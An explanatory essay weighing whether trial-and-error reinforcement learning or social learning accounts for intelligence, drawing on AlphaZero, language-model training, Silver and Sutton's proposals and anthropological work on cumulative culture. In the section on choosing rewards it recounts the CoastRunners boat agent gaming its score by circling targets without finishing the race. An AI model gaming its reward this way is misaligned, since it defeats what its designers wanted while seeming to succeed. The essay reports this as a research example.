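# Can trial, error and social learning explain intelligence in artificial systems?

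## The question and its two parts

Researchers disagree about where intelligence comes from. Some think an agent becomes intelligent through trial and error and by learning what others already know. Others think this wouldn't get an agent far unless it started with a general capacity for thought, which evolution gave to humans and engineers would have to design into a machine. For a long time, philosophers and psychologists had only people and animals to argue about, but engineers can build an artificial system each way and compare the two.

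The chess program Stockfish, which won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2016, relied at that time on rules of thumb that people had written. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), Stockfish scored a position by checking a list of features (the value of the pieces, the pawn structure, the safety of the king, whether a side still had both bishops), multiplying each by a weight and adding up the results. It searched ahead through about 70 million positions a second, and also used a book of openings and a table of solved endgames.

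Silver and his colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built their own program, AlphaZero, with none of this. They gave it the rules of chess and a neural network, which is a large adjustable function. This one takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, $p$, and a forecast of the result, $v$. Its settings were random at first. AlphaZero then played both sides of one game after another. At each move a search through possible continuations improved on the network's first guess and produced better move probabilities, $\pi$. At the end of the game the rules gave a result $z$: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training adjusted the network so as to shrink

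$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p,$$

plus a small term that keeps the settings from growing too large. In words, the forecast moves toward what happened and the first guess moves toward what the search found.

AlphaZero trained for nine hours on about 5,000 specialised chips, playing 44 million games, and then played Stockfish a hundred times. It won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining only about 80,000 positions a second. The two programs ran on different hardware, so the score is not a clean comparison of their methods. But it does show that a program can play chess at the highest level without anyone telling it that a king needs shelter.

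Stockfish has since moved in the same direction. In 2024 its developers removed the last of the handwritten evaluation, leaving a neural network to evaluate positions. For version 19, from 2026, they trained that network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, an open-source network that follows AlphaZero's method. But people still choose the network's inputs, and the same release dropped some about threats and added new ones about pairs of pawns. In Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn the game from records or from play.

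### One thing, or built in?

People who doubt that learning is enough sometimes describe intelligence as a single designed capacity. That phrase combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. "Single" means that intelligence is one thing, so whatever makes an agent good at algebra also makes it good at planning a journey. "Designed" means that the agent has it before it learns anything, because it evolved or an engineer built it in.

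Someone has held each of the four combinations or built a working system that fits it. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the late 1950s, applied one handwritten search method to every problem it received. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) represents the opposite combination. It argues that intelligence emerges in networks of agents that compete with, cooperate with and learn from one another, and is not a property of a lone agent.

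| | Built in | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| **One thing** | The General Problem Solver: one search method, written by hand | AlphaZero, within chess: one network that self-play shaped |
| **Many things** | Stockfish in 2016: dozens of handwritten features and search rules | Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues: abilities that arise among many interacting agents |

AlphaZero fits its category with a qualification. DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi but trained a separate copy for each, so the "one thing" is one thing per game. David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of learning from reward, make a far larger claim of this kind about intelligence in general.

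Research on human intelligence gives a mixed answer to whether intelligence is one ability or many. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) summarises the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the dominant model in intelligence testing, which arranges abilities in three layers. Dozens of narrow skills are at the bottom, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning are in the middle, and the general factor, or *g*, is at the top. *g* is the statistical dimension that accounts for why people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same theory and stresses the lower layers, describing human cognition as "not a monolithic capability" but many distinct abilities that evolution honed.

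Evidence on one claim is easy to mistake for evidence on the other. If test scores correlate strongly, that supports "single", but the common cause could be good schooling just as well as good genes. Similarly, AlphaZero's record is strong evidence that a machine can learn chess knowledge that people used to code by hand, but it is almost no evidence on whether the same learning would produce competence at anything else.

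### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing set out most of this dispute in 1948, before any machine could be used to test it. His report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, takes the human brain as its guide. People need a suitable education to realise their potential, and Turing investigated a similar process for machines. He defined "unorganised machines" as networks of simple parts that nobody has wired up for a particular purpose, and suggested that a human infant's cortex is one. He then described how rewards and punishments could organise such a machine. In one case he continued the process until the machine resembled the ACE, the general-purpose computer that the laboratory was then developing.

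Turing also remarked in the report that an isolated man develops no intellectual power, and that a person has to live among others and spend roughly the first twenty years of life absorbing their techniques.

Two years later Turing used some arithmetic to argue for learning. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he reckoned, some sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program that could pass for a human in conversation, if they discarded nothing. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that such a program would be easy to write.

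Turing's teaching rule was that whatever the machine did shortly before a punishment should become less likely to happen again, and whatever it did shortly before a reward more likely. He tried this on one small machine but did not consider the experiment a real success. He also argued that if the teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing words and being hit for each mistake would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to give instructions in some language as well. He left open whether to keep the child machine as simple as possible or give it a complete system of logical inference from the start.

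### Trial and error, social learning, general intelligence

Trial and error means learning by acting, observing the result, and repeating what worked. In reinforcement learning (RL), the machine version, a system adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward, a number that scores its actions. AlphaZero used a form of RL called self-play, in which the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the learner. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that a beginner training against a grandmaster would never win, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. In self-play, the opponent is beatable and improves at the same pace as the learner. They call the resulting sequence of increasingly hard challenges an autocurriculum, which arises because other agents are learning too.

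Social learning means acquiring behaviour or knowledge from others by observing them, imitating them, being taught by them or using their records. Knowledge can accumulate when each generation starts from what earlier ones found. Researchers call the result cumulative culture, and some think it explains most of what sets human intelligence apart.

In practice the two kinds of learning mix. An apprentice watches the master, then practises and learns from mistakes. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues mention RL agents that learned, by trial and error, to follow a better-informed agent through a maze because copying it helped them.

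"General intelligence" is the hardest of these terms to define, and researchers can use it for quite different achievements. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize breadth. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, and storing new long-term memories. Each is worth up to 10%, and a total of 100% is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received the full 10% for mathematics and 0% for memory storage.

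François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill is only the output of intelligence. If two systems start with similar knowledge and have similar experience, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

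These definitions can rate the same machine in opposite ways. A system that passed every task on the Hendrycks list after the equivalent of a million years of practice on each would be AGI by the breadth definition, but Chollet would count all that practice against it. Someone who played chess around the clock, at an hour a game, would need about 5,000 years to get through AlphaZero's 44 million games, so on his measure AlphaZero is a strong player but a poor learner. A system that could master any new board game in an afternoon, but knew no history and could not see, would do well on Chollet's measure over that range of tasks and fail on breadth. Trial and error is therefore much easier to defend under the breadth definition, which sets no limit on the number of trials.

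Both definitions have unresolved problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of competing definitions of AGI, objects that breadth across known domains differs from coping with new conditions, and that the breadth definition leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough. Averaging the scores is also a problem. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out that a person with an extreme deficit in one area usually cannot function normally, and argues for treating machines the same way. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten scores is 57%, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero.

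### How a language model is made

The argument today centres on language models, and their makers train them using both copying and trial and error. Most companies keep the details private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published everything about its Olmo 3 models, so *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is a good guide to the order of the training stages.

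Pretraining comes first. The model reads text and learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly human writing, followed by two shorter rounds on selected material. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but continues text and does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

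Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. They apply the same formula as before to the words of the answers. For the Olmo version that reasons step by step, the examples included long machine-written chains of reasoning, so the model was partly copying other models.

Human ratings come in at the third stage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers make use of the fact that it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. People compare pairs of answers from the model, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and RL adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*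 (2026) notes that there is usually a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Human raters are no longer strictly necessary. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used an existing reward model and collected no new human labels. Ettinger and colleagues used a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on a fixed set of better and worse answers and needs no reward model. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers who want a model for reasoning or for carrying out tasks often skip the preference stage.

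The fourth stage is RL on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that must pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and the correct ones earn the reward. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that such tasks are preferable where they exist because a program's check gives an unambiguous result, while a reward model only estimates human taste and adds noise.

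A simple way to tell which of these steps are copying is to ask who wrote the text that the model learns from. Pretraining and fine-tuning on worked examples are copying, because somebody else wrote the text and the model is trained to match it. In the RL stages, the model writes the text itself and receives a score afterwards, and training maximises the average reward over its own attempts. RL on checkable tasks is therefore trial and error. So is RL on human ratings, though its scores come from a judge that developers trained to copy human judgements. Direct preference optimisation is closer to copying, since the answers are there before training starts.

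Copying took up most of the training time for Olmo 3. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train. Pretraining and its two follow-up rounds used about 47 of them, and worked examples, preference tuning and RL shared the other nine. This is one model from 2025, and other developers may divide the time very differently. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that the published text a model copies is mostly finished work, which rarely includes the failed attempts and objections behind it.

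Once developers release the model, its weights stay fixed in ordinary use. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction stays in the text of that conversation and can influence later replies, but it doesn't change the network. Some products save notes to a file and feed them back in later. Learning during use without losing earlier learning is called continual learning, and its absence is a large part of why GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage. Developers also collect new data and train new versions, so the product changes over the months.

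### Where the design sits

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. They also list what they supplied: perfect knowledge of the rules, a network whose structure matches the grid of the board, random variation in the moves scaled to the typical number of legal moves, and a cut-off for games that ran too long. People also wrote the search procedure and the learning rule. AlphaZero had no chess knowledge beyond the rules when it started, but it did have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others before it has seen any data.

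Engineers also choose a language model's network, its training goal of next-token prediction, the texts it is trained on, and what earns a reward.

A learning algorithm is itself designed, so nobody in this dispute can be defending learning without design. People disagree about how much design an intelligent system needs and where that design has to be. Designers can supply conclusions, as people did when they told Stockfish what a safe king looks like. They can design the structure of the learner, which is where those who believe in inborn capacities think the important part lies. Or they can put most of the design into the learning rule and the surroundings, meaning the data, the opponents and the rewards. Turing expected even the design work to involve trial and error. He thought nobody would find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see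 how well it learned, and then try another.

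## The case that trial and error is enough

People who think trial and error is enough want designers to supply a learning rule, a rich environment and a reward, and to leave the rest to the learner. Psychology had a rule of this kind long before computers existed. In experiments published in 1898, Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A box opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. At first a cat would scratch and bite at everything until it worked the catch by accident. Over many trials it got out faster. Because the times fell gradually, Thorndike concluded that success had strengthened the habit of working the catch, and that the cat had not reasoned its way to the answer.

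He later called this the law of effect. Responses that lead to satisfaction in a situation become more likely when it recurs, and responses that lead to discomfort become less likely. Turing's rule for teaching his child machine is nearly the same.

### From the puzzle box to an equation

Reinforcement learning runs this process as a loop. The agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, and the agent chooses again. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines the agent as only the part that makes decisions, so a robot's arm belongs to the environment, as do all other agents. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over many steps, though later rewards may count for less.

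A very simple learning rule keeps an estimate $Q$ of the reward that each action brings, and corrects the estimate after every try:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r - Q).$$

Here $r$ is the reward that just arrived and $\alpha$, the learning rate, is the share of the error to correct. Suppose that a lever always pays a reward of 1, the estimate for pressing it starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Three presses give:

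1. $0 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0) = 0.1$
2. $0.1 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.1) = 0.19$
3. $0.19 + 0.1 \times (1 - 0.19) = 0.271$

The steps shrink as the estimate approaches the true value. After $n$ rewarded presses, the estimate is $1 - 0.9^n$, which passes 0.9 at the 22nd press. If the fourth press brought no reward, the estimate would fall from 0.271 to about 0.244. An agent that usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally picks at random, will therefore press the lever more and more often, as Thorndike's law predicts.

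This rule fails when the reward comes late. Suppose the lever is in a second room and the agent has to open a door to reach it. Opening the door pays nothing, so its estimate would stay at 0 forever. The usual repair is to add the best estimate available in the next situation, $\max Q'$, to the reward:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha (r + \max Q' - Q).$$

With the lever's estimated value at 0.271, the estimate for opening the door now rises from 0 to $0.1 \times 0.271$, or about 0.027. Over many visits, the lever's value spreads back to the door, and from there to whatever leads to the door. Sutton published the general idea, temporal-difference learning, in 1988. Chess has too many positions for a table of estimates, but AlphaZero's training corrected its network's forecasts in much the same way.

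### One reward, many abilities

Nothing in these equations mentions language, memory or planning. The claim of *Reward is enough* is that such abilities will appear anyway. Its argument goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is a flexible ability to achieve goals.
2. Rewards can express a very wide range of goals.
3. In a rich environment, an agent needs many different abilities to collect a lot of reward.
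4. So any agent that does collect a lot of reward there has those abilities.
5. The most general way to get such an agent is to let it learn by trial and error.
6. A powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment will in practice develop general intelligence.

The paper's main example is a squirrel whose only goal is to avoid hunger. To do that, it has to identify good nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember where they are, and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. Nobody rewards the squirrel for having a good memory, but it needs one to eat.

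AI researchers have more often given each ability its own objective, such as labelling pictures correctly for vision. Silver and colleagues think this leaves out why an ability exists (an animal classifies crocodiles to avoid being eaten) and how the abilities fit together. They point to Go, where researchers used to work on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had great trouble combining them. AlphaZero's only objective was to win, and it learned all of these as parts of one way of playing.

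Silver and colleagues hypothesize that a program would learn language because it was rewarded for something else, like food, and talking helped it get some. This is a stronger claim than that a program can learn to produce grammatical sentences if it is rewarded for them. The hypothesis also takes a position on whether intelligence is one thing. The agent has a single goal but many abilities that serve it, and it learns most of them.

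A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, through evolution in animals and design in machines. They expect learning to matter more in richer environments. A human might be born in the Arctic or on the savannah, and no brain could hold in advance the knowledge needed for every possible life.

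Step 4 is nearly true by definition. If a task can't be done without memory, then whatever does the task has memory, but this doesn't explain how to build it. The argument depends mostly on step 6, which the paper presents as a conjecture. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need, so an agent could support the hypothesis and still count as a poor learner on Chollet's measure.

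### Why human data might set a ceiling

By 2025 the most general AI systems were language models, which had learned mainly by copying human text. This seems to count against the view that trial and error is enough, and Silver and Sutton tried to explain it that April in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that agents like AlphaZero did superbly in simulators with one exact reward but never moved on to open-ended, real-world problems. On their account, researchers switched to human text because it covers a huge range of tasks, and they got much broader systems but gave up a system's ability to discover things for itself.

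Silver and Sutton expect that relying on human data will stop being worthwhile. Developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also can't contain a theorem that nobody has thought of. And when experts score a model's answers, they give low scores to good ideas whose value they don't recognise, so training makes the model less likely to produce those ideas. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on human reasoning from a thousand years ago, which would explain physical problems in terms of gods. A system that only copied people couldn't move beyond those explanations as people did, by running experiments.

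The main parts of their alternative are a stream of experience and grounded rewards. A stream of experience continues over the system's lifetime instead of being split into many short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow somebody's sleep and exercise for months, see which advice helped, and change what it recommends. A grounded reward measures what an action led to. If someone eats a cake and reports that it was good, that report is a grounded reward, even though it comes from a human. An expert's approval of the recipe is not, because the expert is judging it before seeing the result.

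Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes formal proofs that a computer can check. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But because it needed the human proofs to start, it is a better argument for adding experience to human data than for discarding that data.

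In November 2026 volunteer mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers from 1859. According to Linford (2026), in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's language model Claude, and dozens of people ran its 17 million lines through a proof checker. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Claude started out by copying human text, so a system that starts that way evidently isn't confined to what humans already know.

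Silver and Sutton can fairly reply that they wrote that imitation "in isolation" was unlikely to be enough, and that developers of models like Claude add a lot of trial and error after the copying. A proof checker's verdict is also about as grounded as a reward can be. But these points support only the weaker claim that a system can't get far beyond humans by copying alone, and they give no reason to leave out human data.

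### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver is now trying to do that. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that wants to build a "superlearner" without any human data. In a *WIRED* interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel that had provided an amazing shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope that such a system could rediscover language and science and then go beyond them. Their firm, Sequoia Capital, co-led the company's first funding round, so they have a financial interest in its success.

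That round raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and valued the company at $5 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Its agents are meant to learn by acting in simulated worlds. In September the company was ten months old and had no product, according to *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026). It doesn't seem to have announced any experimental results by December.

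Many researchers expect the bet to fail, or at least think it unnecessary. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some people at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can still go a long way. Even Sutton may have doubts about the simulated worlds. He has cofounded a different company, Oak Lab, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes his view that the real world is massively more complex than any simulator.

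### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Ineffable hasn't published anything yet, so the best evidence for learning without human data is a series of four game-playing programs from DeepMind. With each new program, the researchers removed something that people had supplied for the previous one.

The first program, AlphaGo, began by copying strong human players. DeepMind trained its network to predict their moves in about 30 million positions, then improved it through self-play. People also programmed in useful features of a position, such as how many empty points surround a group of stones.

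| Program | What DeepMind took out | Result | What people still supplied, besides the network and learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing yet | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 | Human games, Go features, rules, search |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games and Go features | Beat the version that had played Lee 100–0 | Rules, symmetry of the board, search |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetry and other assumptions special to Go | Beat a version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40; also mastered chess and shogi | Rules, search |
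| MuZero (2019) | The rules, within the search | Matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly passed it at Go; also learned 57 Atari games | Search, and a simulator that enforces the rules |

AlphaZero looks ahead by applying the rules to work out which position a move would lead to. MuZero instead looks ahead with a model learned from experience, which predicts the reward, the promising next moves and the likely outcome. It still gets a list of the legal moves in the current position, and during training a simulator written by people still determines who has won.

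People usually measure the gain in Elo points, a scale on which a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. The system's rating rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000. Huang and Lin attribute this rise to removing human training data, but that gives the removal too much credit. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network, and in DeepMind's own tests the changes to the network were worth many hundreds of points.

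A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, an intermediate program that combined the improved network with human games and handwritten features. DeepMind rated it at 4,858. AlphaGo Zero, which did without the human knowledge, was rated at 5,185, though the gap of roughly 330 points may partly reflect differences in training. DeepMind also trained a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network on human games alone. The copy was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in playing strength within a day. This seems like the cleanest result in the series, because it shows that learning to play Go like a human is different from learning to win, and that the copying wasn't needed.

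### Marcus's objection

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that much was still built into the programs, including the rules, the search and a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same pattern detectors at every point on the board, which suits Go because a shape often means the same thing wherever it occurs. Marcus took the programs' success as evidence for building in the right structure from the start.

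One of DeepMind's own results supports his argument. Without the search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055, about 2,100 points below the full program. The handwritten search therefore added several times as many points during play as the human knowledge that DeepMind had removed.

Defenders reply that it matters what kind of thing people build in. Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that, across the history of AI, methods that use more and more computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject, and that search and learning are the two that keep improving with scale. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* counts today's language models as further examples. On this view the search isn't knowledge about Go, since DeepMind used much the same one for chess and shogi. MuZero later did without the rules that Marcus had listed.

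This reply works for knowledge about particular games but less well for intelligence in general, because looking ahead move by move itself suits board games, where both players see everything and a computer can play millions of games quickly. The same search might not help an agent run a company or raise a child.

### Finding the first reward

A learner that starts with nothing faces a practical problem before any of this matters. It can only repeat what worked once something has worked. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after making 20 yes-or-no choices correctly in a row. If it guesses, its chance of success is

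$$\frac{1}{2^{20}} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

so it will need about a million tries on average. Until then every reward is 0, every estimate stays at 0, and the update rule has nothing to work with. Each further choice doubles the wait. With 40 choices it is about a trillion tries, and most things worth doing in life involve more than 40 choices.

Defenders point out that rewards are rarely this sparse in real environments. Silver and colleagues include intermediate rewards in their definition of the problem, and say that learning over a long stream is impossible without them. If the agent also gets a reward after the tenth correct choice, it needs about 1,024 tries for the first half and another 1,024 for the second. If it gets one after every correct choice, it needs at most 40 guesses in total. Self-play helps in a similar way, because under the usual scoring one side wins every game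 of Go, even if both play at random.

When the environment gives no reward along the way, the designer can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get through a long series of ladders and jumps before scoring, and DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent scored zero. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, trained one network to predict the output of another and gave their agent a bonus wherever the prediction was bad, which was mostly on screens it hadn't seen before. The agent beat the average human score without seeing any human play. Such bonuses can also hinder an agent. In a related experiment, an agent looking for the exit of a maze slowed down badly when the maze had a television whose channels it could change.

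In more recent work, researchers at MIT left 13 agents to explore a simulated island for 30 hours with no task, as Infobae's *MIT descubre que los agentes de IA sin tareas asignadas* (2026) reports. The agents climbed rocks, stacked blocks and invented games. Six of them separately discovered that a block goes further when thrown mid-jump, which the simulation's designers hadn't known. When the researchers later set tasks, these agents generally did better than identical ones that were new to the island.

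The discoveries helped. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala virtuální tělo a volnost. Při hraní objevila nečekané fyzikální zákonitosti* describes a test in which the researchers deleted the throwing trick from one agent's notes. Its time to get a first block onto a tall spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But all 13 agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so they started with a vast amount of knowledge copied from humans, including how people amuse themselves when bored. The study shows that exploring without a reward can help such an agent, but it provides very little evidence about an agent that starts with no knowledge.

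Human data may be the most effective solution to the problem of exploration. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that it reduced the need to explore. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game *StarCraft II* in 2019, began by imitating human games, and its developers reported that the human data was critical to its performance. A *StarCraft* player has far more options at each moment than a Go player, and random play rarely finds a good strategy. Three of the people who built AlphaStar with Silver have joined Ineffable, where they will have to work without human data in worlds that are supposed to be even richer.

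### Choosing the reward

Frequent rewards make exploration easier, but someone has to decide what to reward. OpenAI's program for the video game *Dota 2*, which beat the world champions in 2019, learned through self-play, without human games. But its developers used their knowledge of the game to write a reward for things like collecting gold and killing opponents. In a sense, they put back some of the human knowledge they had left out by not using human games.

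Reinforcement learning can take researchers a lot of manual work. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, they still design environments, define tasks, arrange them in order of difficulty and write the programs that check success. The article is about Induction Labs, which wants models to generate more of their own experience. By the company's own measurement, its method reached up to five times as many different situations as a fixed strategy.

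Silver and colleagues answer that the exact choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel that maximised its survival time, or minimised its pain, would need nearly the same perception, memory and movement as one that minimised its hunger. If that's right, almost any reward will produce intelligence in a rich enough world, and designers don't have to find a particular one. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it in an environment nearly as rich as Silver and colleagues have in mind.

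It also explains only where abilities come from, not what the agent will use them for. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described an agent they had trained on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. They wanted it to finish the race, but they used the game's score as the reward, and the score went up when the boat hit targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players, even though it crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race.

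Silver and Sutton accept that one fixed reward doesn't look suitable for an assistant that has to do what different people ask, so they suggest making the reward adjustable. A neural network would take in what the user says and what happens in the environment, and output the reward as a number. If the user wants to learn Spanish, the reward might be based on their exam results. If the user is unhappy with the results, their feedback would change the network so that it picks better signals. The system would learn which reward to give more slowly than the agent learns how to get it. They think this would let people correct a bad reward before it did serious harm, though they add that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed.

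The proposal is sensible, but it makes the agent depend again on human judgement, which was supposed to be what limited its performance. Silver and Sutton would say that the user is judging results, like the person who judges the cake by eating it. That works when the results are quick and easy to see. A patient can report next week whether their back still hurts, but it may take decades to find out whether a new theory of economics was any good. In the meantime, the agent would have to learn from what people think of the theory.

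## The case that intelligence comes from social learning

Slow results make trial and error hard for people too. The Tukano of the Colombian Amazon eat bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) how Tukano women scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would get rid of the bitter taste and the stomach trouble. A cook who experimented would therefore find a much shorter recipe that seemed to work, but the remaining cyanide might make her family ill years later. She does better to copy her mother, even if neither can explain the extra steps.

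Henrich and others think that much of human intelligence is like this recipe. They think a person who had to work everything out alone would do little better than other apes, and that humans manage so much because each person starts with what earlier people discovered. Some of these researchers claim that a child's ability to reason and plan develops through contact with other people. Others claim that intelligence belongs to the community, and that each member has only part of its knowledge. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other.

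### From other people into the child

Around 1930, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that every higher mental ability appears twice in a child's development, first between people and later inside the child. One of his examples was how babies learn to point. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, and its hand stays in the air. Its mother sees this and brings the toy. At first only she treats the movement as a message, but after enough repetitions the baby makes it to get her attention. Vygotsky thought that planning develops in a similar way. An adult talks a child through a task, the child starts giving itself instructions aloud, and eventually it gives them silently.

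Vygotsky also thought that testing children alone was misleading. He described two ten-year-olds who could both solve problems on their own at the level of an average eight-year-old. With hints from an adult, one reached the level of a typical twelve-year-old and the other only that of a nine-year-old. He called the distance between what a child can do alone and what it can do with help the zone of proximal development, and expected it to predict what the child would soon manage alone. He accepted that basic memory and attention were biological, but thought that culture reorganised them.

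### The ratchet and the collective brain

The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who has compared children with apes for decades, tried to explain why only humans build up knowledge on a large scale. Chimpanzees invent useful things, such as ways to crack nuts, but their inventions rarely improve from one generation to the next. Tomasello argued in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999) that humans copy accurately enough to keep an improvement until someone adds another. He compared this to a ratchet, which turns forward but can't slip back. Building up knowledge this way requires both invention and accurate copying, and he thought other apes lacked accurate copying.

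In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On problems about learning from others, communicating and reading intentions, the children got about 74% right and the apes about 35%. If humans started with a better all-purpose brain, the children should have been ahead on everything, so the result suggests an early advantage specifically in social skills. A fair objection is that humans ran all the tests, so the apes had to learn from another species and the children didn't.

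Henrich makes the claim about groups. He calls a community that shares its knowledge a collective brain, and in 2004 he published a model of how it can lose a skill. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, summarises the idea: everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation, and most fall short, but occasionally someone does better than the person they copied. This is more likely if more people try. In Henrich's equation, average skill changes each generation by

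$$\Delta \bar z = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N),$$

where $\alpha$ is how far a typical copy falls short, $\beta$ is how much the copies vary, and $N$ is the number of learners. If $\alpha$ is seven times $\beta$, the community needs about 616 learners to keep the skill at the same level. If the skill is a little harder and $\alpha$ is eight times $\beta$, it needs about 1,674. In a smaller community the skill declines, even though nobody has become less intelligent.

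Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools, and by the time Europeans arrived they had one of the simplest toolkits on record. Other anthropologists dispute his explanation. The Tasmanians may have given up tools they no longer needed, and in some comparisons of hunter-gatherer societies, the risk of running out of food predicts the variety of tools better than population does. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021) argue more broadly in *Beyond social learning* that researchers have concentrated so much on social learning that they neglect other mechanisms of cultural change.

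### Whether imitation is inborn

Henrich and Tomasello both think that people learn most of what they know, but that evolution gave them special inborn abilities to learn from others. Henrich thinks natural selection favoured people who copied well and chose the right people to copy, such as successful or prestigious people. Tomasello thinks it favoured the ability to share a goal with someone and attend to the same thing.

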